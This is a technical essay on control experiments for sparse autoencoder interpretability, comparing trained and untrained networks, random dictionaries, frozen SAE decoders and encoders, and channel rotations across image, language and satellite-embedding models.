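I think this reply successfully defends SAEs, but not the claim that features show what a network learned. If the SAE is accurate in both networks, then an accurate SAE finds monosemantic features in a network given photographs or text, whether or not the network was trained. Anyone who wants to study learning still has to find the features that only the trained network has.

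The difficulty depends on the subject. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because rare words often correspond directly to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, needn't be rare in the data. Images probably contain both kinds of property. A patch of red is visible in the pixels, but recognizing that it belongs to a fire engine takes much more processing.

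### Choosing how to randomize

The result depends on how the weights are randomized. On many of the measures Heap and colleagues used, models whose weights had been replaced with random ones were closer to the trained model than the untrained model was. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their replacement method kept the size reached after training. A researcher who compares a trained network only with its starting point could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for a difference in what the network has learned.

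Keeping some trained parts makes the control stricter but changes what it tests. If a language model with random layers and trained embeddings has features that look as good as the trained model's, the trained model's later layers may have added little, but the features could still reflect what the embeddings learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including randomizing one block of layers at a time and using checkpoints from partway through training. For a convolutional network, checkpoints could show whether SAE features for objects appear at about the same time as AlexNet's object detectors did.

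Shuffling the weights of a convolutional network can preserve some of what it learned. If a team shuffles the weights within each filter but keeps the red, green and blue weights separate, the sum for each color stays the same, so a filter that learned to detect red will still detect red. To remove what the filter learned, the team has to mix weights across colors and across filters.

Batch normalization can cause the opposite problem. A trained ResNet-50 stores the average and spread of each channel's activity and uses them to rescale the channel. These values are wrong for random weights and could leave some channels permanently off or on. The untrained network would then look worse than it should, making the trained features seem more impressive. Recalculating the values from some photographs run through the random network would fix this.

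The comparison also needs more features than an estimate for a single network. If 70% of the trained network's features and 60% of the untrained network's are monosemantic, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points with 60 features sampled from each network, 13 points with 100, and 5 points with about 690. Raters should again work blind, and the team should repeat the control with several sets of random weights, since one set might be unusually easy or hard to interpret.

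## Random dictionaries as a control

Researchers can keep the trained network and randomize the dictionary to test how much of a feature's apparent meaning comes from learning the dictionary. If random directions look as monosemantic as learned ones, a feature's apparent monosemanticity is no evidence that the SAE has found a direction the network uses. Using an untrained network instead tests how much of the apparent meaning comes from the network's training.

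Researchers ran this test on units in image networks long before they ran it on SAEs, and two of the early results seem to contradict each other.

### Random directions in image networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random mixtures of units. If **x** is a layer's activation vector for an image, the top images for unit *i* are those with the largest **x** · **e**_i, where **e**_i has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The paper replaced **e**_i with a random vector **v** and looked at the images with the largest **x** · **v**.

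"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared random directions with single units in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The images that most activated a random direction shared visible traits, such as a loop at the lower left, just as the images that most activated a single unit did. AlexNet gave similar results on ImageNet photographs. The paper concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

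They judged the images by eye and printed only a few rows. With just ten digits in the data, the top ten images for almost any direction will probably include several of the same digit. But the finding also held up in BERT, where Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in the top sentences and found them about as often for random directions as for neurons.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) reached the opposite conclusion. The study applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. This gives 256 new, mutually perpendicular directions, each a mix of all the original channels. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it.

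They scored each channel and each new direction against 1,197 concepts that people had labeled in photographs. For each one, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all image positions. If *M* is the area above the threshold and *L* is the area labeled with a concept, the score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

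A channel counted as a detector for its best concept if this score was above 0.04. The researchers counted how many different concepts had a detector in the layer. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original, and partial rotations reduced the number less.

A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reports ten repetitions on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and the other on ImageNet, and the count fell in both. The researchers also retrained the later layers of a places network on rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, even though far fewer of the rotated layer's directions matched a named concept.

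### Why the two results differ

The two teams looked at different amounts of each direction's activity. Szegedy and colleagues looked at about ten digits per direction, whereas a 0.5% threshold over 10,000 photographs, each with a 13-by-13 grid of positions, would take in 8,450 positions. In the longer version, for example, the top images for one random mixture consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than the best single channel did.

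They also used different criteria, with Szegedy and colleagues accepting any trait that the images shared and Bau and colleagues accepting only traits among the labeled concepts. A direction for loops at the lower left would have scored nothing under the second criterion.

A random direction can have coherent top images and still be a poor detector. In a 256-channel layer, a random direction gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative. Suppose that a lamp channel has an activation of 10 at a lamp, where 50 other channels have activations of 3. The lamp channel changes the weighted sum by about 0.6, while the other 50 together typically change it by about 1.3, so lamps don't stand out. An image gets a very high sum only if many channels happen to raise it. Similar images have similar activations, so the few images with very high sums tend to look alike.

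The rotation experiment is good evidence that AlexNet's channels match human concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that the channels are monosemantic, because a channel needs a score of only 0.04 to pass. If the area where a channel exceeds its threshold is the same size as the area the concept covers, the channel passes when only 8% of its area falls on the concept.

The result may also depend on the network. An AlexNet trained with batch normalization had far fewer detectors, and Bau and colleagues suspect that normalization lets the axes rotate freely during training. Rotating the channels of such a network might therefore reduce their interpretability less.

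### Random patches and random numbers

Neither experiment involved sparsity. An SAE uses only a few of its directions for each input, and even random directions could be useful if those few are chosen well. Coates and Ng (2011) tested this in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* by choosing the dictionary independently of the method used to encode an image with it.

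They worked directly on the pixels of small color photographs, with no network in between. Each dictionary had 1,600 items, each describing a 6-by-6-pixel patch. One encoder, sparse coding, searches for the best combination of a few items for each patch. The other main encoder multiplies the patch by each item and sets results below a fixed threshold to zero, much as an SAE does. They then trained a simple classifier on the encoded photographs and measured how accurately it recognized objects.

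| Dictionary | Accuracy with sparse coding | Accuracy with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Patches drawn at random from the photographs | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned by an early kind of sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Learned by matching pursuit, the best method | 79.0% | 79.4% |

Changing the encoder could matter more than changing the dictionary. One learned dictionary gave 71.4% accuracy with its usual encoder and 78.7% with sparse coding. On a second dataset, of photographed objects against cluttered backgrounds, randomly drawn patches reached 95.0% with sparse coding, compared with 94.1% and 94.2% for the learned dictionaries.

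The table also shows two kinds of random dictionary. One is made of random numbers, which ignore the data, and the other is made of randomly drawn patches, which have the colors and edges of real photographs without any training. The patches did as well as the sparse autoencoder's dictionary or better. An SAE that beats random numbers may therefore have learned only where the data lie, and a dictionary of randomly drawn activation vectors would be a harder control to beat.

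Accuracy measures how useful all 1,600 items are together, so a dictionary could do well on this test even if no single item had a describable meaning.

### Three partly random SAEs

The experiments on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* apply the same idea to modern SAEs. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, then trained three kinds of control on the same data:

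- In the frozen decoder, the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction is random and never changes. Training still adjusts the encoder, which decides when each feature fires.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine how strongly each input drives a feature are random and never change. Training still adjusts the threshold for firing and the direction the feature adds.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. After each training step, the software pulls back any direction that has moved too far. Training adjusts the encoder freely.

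The researchers compared these with the ordinary SAE on four measures. The first is the share of the layer's variance that the reconstruction explains.

The second is an explanation score. They drew 200 random features from each SAE, excluding any that fired on fewer than one token in a million. A language model described each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating texts. Another model then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on each of 100 new texts, half of which activated it at varying strengths. Guessing would score 0.5.

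The third measure, probing, tests how well a single feature predicts some property of a text, such as positive sentiment, using the feature that best separates texts with and without that property. Guessing scores 0.5 here too. The fourth, editing, replaces some of the active features for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

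The table gives the results for an SAE design called BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active features per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder had an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder.

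According to the abstract, the controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control did this well on both tasks. The frozen decoder was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was further behind trained SAEs at probing.

The researchers also ran significance tests across three layers, two of the SAE designs and five versions of the controls, with three training runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. A test based on three runs can easily miss a real difference, so the nonsignificant results aren't good evidence that the controls match the trained SAE.

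One accidental result suggests that the editing test can be very insensitive. In another language model, Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 for probing accuracy. It still scored 0.485 for editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. Similar editing scores on that layer are therefore very weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The scores on the Gemma layer in the table are more spread out.

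### What each control leaves free to learn

Claims of monosemanticity are mostly about when a feature fires, and training still determines that when the decoder is frozen. The encoder has to rebuild each activation vector from random directions, so it will tend to use those that already point roughly toward the vector. Each feature then fires on inputs near its direction, and those inputs resemble one another, as the top images for random directions did. The encoder can improve on this because its weights don't have to match the frozen directions.

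A frozen-decoder feature that looks monosemantic therefore shows that a feature can fire on one kind of input while adding an arbitrary direction to the reconstruction. It doesn't show that random firing patterns look monosemantic. Steering and editing use the direction, so the frozen decoder should do badly at both, and its editing score was the lowest in the table.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If **d**₀ is the starting direction and **u** is any direction perpendicular to it, training can reach

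$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with **u**. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random starting point. Any feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever it needs to represent. By luck alone, the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

Features can also combine to match a target more closely than any one of them does. Suppose that ten features turn toward the same target until each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, and that they fire equally. Their shares of the target add up to 10 × 0.6 = 6, while their random parts point in different directions and add up to only about 0.8 × √10 = 2.5. The sum therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the target.

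The researchers calculate that a target has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. This rules out a feature that points exactly at the target, but not one that points partly toward it. They chose the limit of 0.8 because most directions in an ordinary SAE had moved little after the first 5% of training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance. The remaining improvement, to 86%, could depend on larger movements later.

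Their test of stricter limits suggests that small movements matter. With directions frozen at the same kind of random start, the SAE explained 0.430 of the variance. With a limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of about 18 degrees, it explained 0.691, closing more than 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. Editing improved from 0.562 to 0.681. Probing didn't improve, so it seems insensitive to these changes in direction.

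The frozen encoder is the strictest of the three tests of monosemanticity, because training can only move a feature's threshold, not change which inputs activate it most strongly. This control clearly does worse than the trained SAE. Only 30% of its features scored above 0.7, and far more should have if they were as easy to explain as ordinary features, which average near 0.90.

Still, 30% is a lot for random firing patterns. A useless description would score 0.7 or more by luck only about once in 25,000 tries. If that rate of 30% held across the whole dictionary, it would amount to about 22,000 features. The researchers print examples from the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, with descriptions such as words for kindness and positive traits. They chose these from the best-scoring features in their samples, so the examples show only that some features with random or nearly random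 parts look monosemantic.

Similar scores for an SAE and its controls don't prove that the SAE learned nothing. TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the true features in the researchers' simplest artificial dataset. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK were as competitive as frozen versions of the other designs. The researchers interpret this as TopK losing its advantage on real data, but the measures may be unable to detect that advantage. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

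### Random SAEs on an image network

An appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* extends the test to images, using the vision transformer CLIP. The controls here are more random than the other three, because the researchers gave the whole SAE random weights and trained none of it. They compared it with ordinary SAEs at four layers, showing ImageNet photographs from the top of each feature's activation range and from its 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles.

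Some trained features in two layers had clearer single meanings than those from the random SAEs. In the other two layers, many trained features were ambiguous, and the researchers say the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp. They judged the features by eye and gave no scores.

They showed only features active less than 0.1% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find specialized features in a trained SAE, but in a random SAE it probably selects unusual features. If activations were centered on zero, a feature with random weights and no threshold would fire on about half of all inputs. A random feature that almost never fires must point away from the layer's average activation, so it responds only to unusual inputs.

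The filter also undoes much of the benefit of showing weaker activations. The percentiles presumably cover only the inputs that activate a feature, so even the photographs with the weakest activations come from the top 0.1% of the dataset, where random directions also tend to look coherent. Drawing features at random from both SAEs, or matching them by density, would make the comparison fairer.

### Satellite images

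Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the frozen decoder as a standard control. They studied networks that turn satellite observations of a small piece of land into a vector, called an embedding. The two main networks, AlphaEarth and Tessera, use transformers and describe each 10-meter square with 64 and 128 numbers, respectively. The SAEs had 1,024 features, with about 16 active at a time.

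On AlphaEarth, the average MonoSemanticity Score was 0.437 with a frozen decoder and between 0.463 and 0.472 for the three types of trained SAE. A feature that responds equally to everything scores 0.262, which is the floor. Above the floor, the frozen decoder reached 83% to 87% of the trained SAEs' score on AlphaEarth and 64% to 66% on Tessera. The trained SAEs had higher averages than every frozen-decoder run, so the difference is probably real, but most of the score above the floor on both sets of embeddings came without learning the directions.

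On AlphaEarth, reconstruction with the best trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen decoder left 22%, about eight times as much. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. Learning the directions therefore makes reconstruction much more accurate, even though it hardly changes how monosemantic the features look.

A random dictionary should be a harder control to beat on a narrow convolutional layer than on Gemma, because the layer has fewer dimensions. According to Benson and colleagues, the closest of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with any given target, compared with about 0.09 for the Gemma dictionary. For Gorton's dictionary of 768 features on 96 channels of InceptionV1, random directions would reach about 0.3.

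Benson and colleagues also tested MMEarth, a ConvNeXt convolutional network with 320 output channels. A trained SAE with 4,096 features left 19% of the variance unexplained, and an SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions left 36%. They didn't calculate MonoSemanticity Scores for this network, but they counted how many kinds of land each feature matched. By that count, 98% of features looked monosemantic in both SAEs.

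### How a feature that matches nothing can pass

The 98% is the share of features that match at most one group of concepts, so it includes features that match none and is less impressive than it sounds. Benson and colleagues compared each feature with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as forest, water and cropland. A feature matches a group if its activation separates a class in that group from other land with a score of at least 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. They treat a match with one group as a sign of monosemanticity and matches with several as a sign of polysemanticity.

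On AlphaEarth, 88% of the features in a trained Matryoshka SAE matched at most one group, but 80% matched none and only 8% matched exactly one. The raw embedding numbers matched a median of 12 groups each.

Sparsity explains most of this. The separation score is the chance that a random pixel of the class has a higher activation than a random pixel of other land, with ties counting as half. For a feature that is either on or off, active on a share *p* of the class and a share *q* of everything else, the score is

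$$A=\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

A feature that never fires outside forests must fire on at least 30% of forest pixels to reach 0.65. But these features fire on only about 1.6% of all pixels on average, so most of them can't match a broad class, whatever they respond to.

Suppose a feature fires on a tenth of all forest, a tenth of all water and a tenth of all built-up land, and on nothing else. It is plainly polysemantic, but its score for each of the three can't exceed 0.55, so it matches no group and passes as monosemantic. A perfect detector for one rare kind of woodland would get the same result. Matching no group therefore gives no information about whether a feature is monosemantic, as Benson and colleagues acknowledge.

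The result is less favorable when only features that match at least one group are counted. In the Matryoshka SAE, 136 of the 672 features that could separate any class better than chance matched at least one group, and only about 40% of those 136 matched exactly one. In the frozen-decoder SAE, 234 features matched at least one group, and just over half of those matched exactly one. Some double matches are legitimate. For example, peat soils and wetlands occur in the same places.

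A better measure would be how specific each feature is to the class that fits it best. The three-way feature above would then score poorly, because its activity is split between forest, water and built-up land. A person would still need to inspect any feature for something missing from the maps.

The comparison also shows that judging features by specificity alone can favor worse detectors. For each of 13 concept groups, the researchers picked the most specific matching SAE feature and the most specific raw number. The SAE features matched only their own group, while the raw numbers matched a median of eight groups. But the raw numbers were better at detecting the group they were picked for, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.75 for the SAE features.

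Learned directions may also help with sensitivity. Benson and colleagues looked for features that respond to woody vegetation in one climate. The best frozen-decoder features had 98% or 99% of their most active locations in the right climate, slightly more than the best trained features. But on a map, they covered only part of each region. The frozen dry-savanna feature was active in the Sahel but not in southern Africa, South America or Australia. The trained features shown in the paper covered much more of their regions. They also varied within small areas of land, whereas the frozen features were active almost everywhere in those areas.

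### Combining the two controls

A random dictionary controls for the SAE's training, while an untrained network controls for the network's training, so an SAE can pass one test and fail the other. Heap and colleagues found readable features using fully trained SAEs on random language models, whereas the frozen controls randomize parts of the SAE and use fully trained networks. A complete test would score all four combinations of trained and randomized SAEs and networks in the same way.

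Suppose that 70% of features look monosemantic when both the network and the dictionary are trained, 55% when only the network is trained, 60% when only the dictionary is trained, and 50% when both are random. Learning the dictionary then adds 15 percentage points in the trained network and 10 in the untrained one, which has learned nothing. Only the remaining 5 points depend on having both a trained network and a learned dictionary. Estimating that difference to within 5 points would take about 1,460 features from each of the four combinations, roughly twice as many per group as comparing two groups to the same precision.

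For claims about when features fire, the random dictionary should have random encoder weights. Each random feature's threshold should make it fire as often as one of the learned features, so that sparsity can't explain any difference between the two dictionaries. For claims about steering, researchers should randomize the decoder directions instead.

Channels have no dictionary to randomize, but a random rotation of the channels serves as an equivalent control. In an untrained network whose weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, rotating a layer's channels before the ReLU makes no difference on average, because it produces another equally likely set of random weights. Rotating them after the ReLU can make a difference, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero in each channel separately. If the researchers rotated AlexNet's channels after the ReLU, part of the 80%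 drop could therefore come from the ReLU. Rotating an untrained AlexNet at the same point would show how much.

Klindt and colleagues ran part of this design. They compared clusters with channels in both a trained and an untrained ResNet-50, but did not include random directions or rotated channels. The table's last column shows what the difference between the two dictionaries isolates, and the last row shows what the difference between the two networks isolates. The bottom right cell is the difference between those differences.

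| | Learned dictionary, or original channels | Random dictionary, or rotated channels | Difference between dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Ordinary SAE features and ordinary channels | Random features and rotated channels of the trained network | Features: what learning the dictionary adds beyond sparsity. Channels: how much better the network's own axes are than random ones |
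| Untrained network | SAE features learned from a random network, and its channels | Random features and rotated channels of a random network | Features: what the SAE learns from the images and the network's design. Channels: the effect of the ReLU |
| Difference between networks | Features: what the network's training adds to learned features. Channels: what it adds to the original channels | Features and channels: what the network's training adds even to random directions | Features: what the SAE finds only because the network has learned it. Channels: how far training, and not the ReLU, lined the channels up with single meanings |
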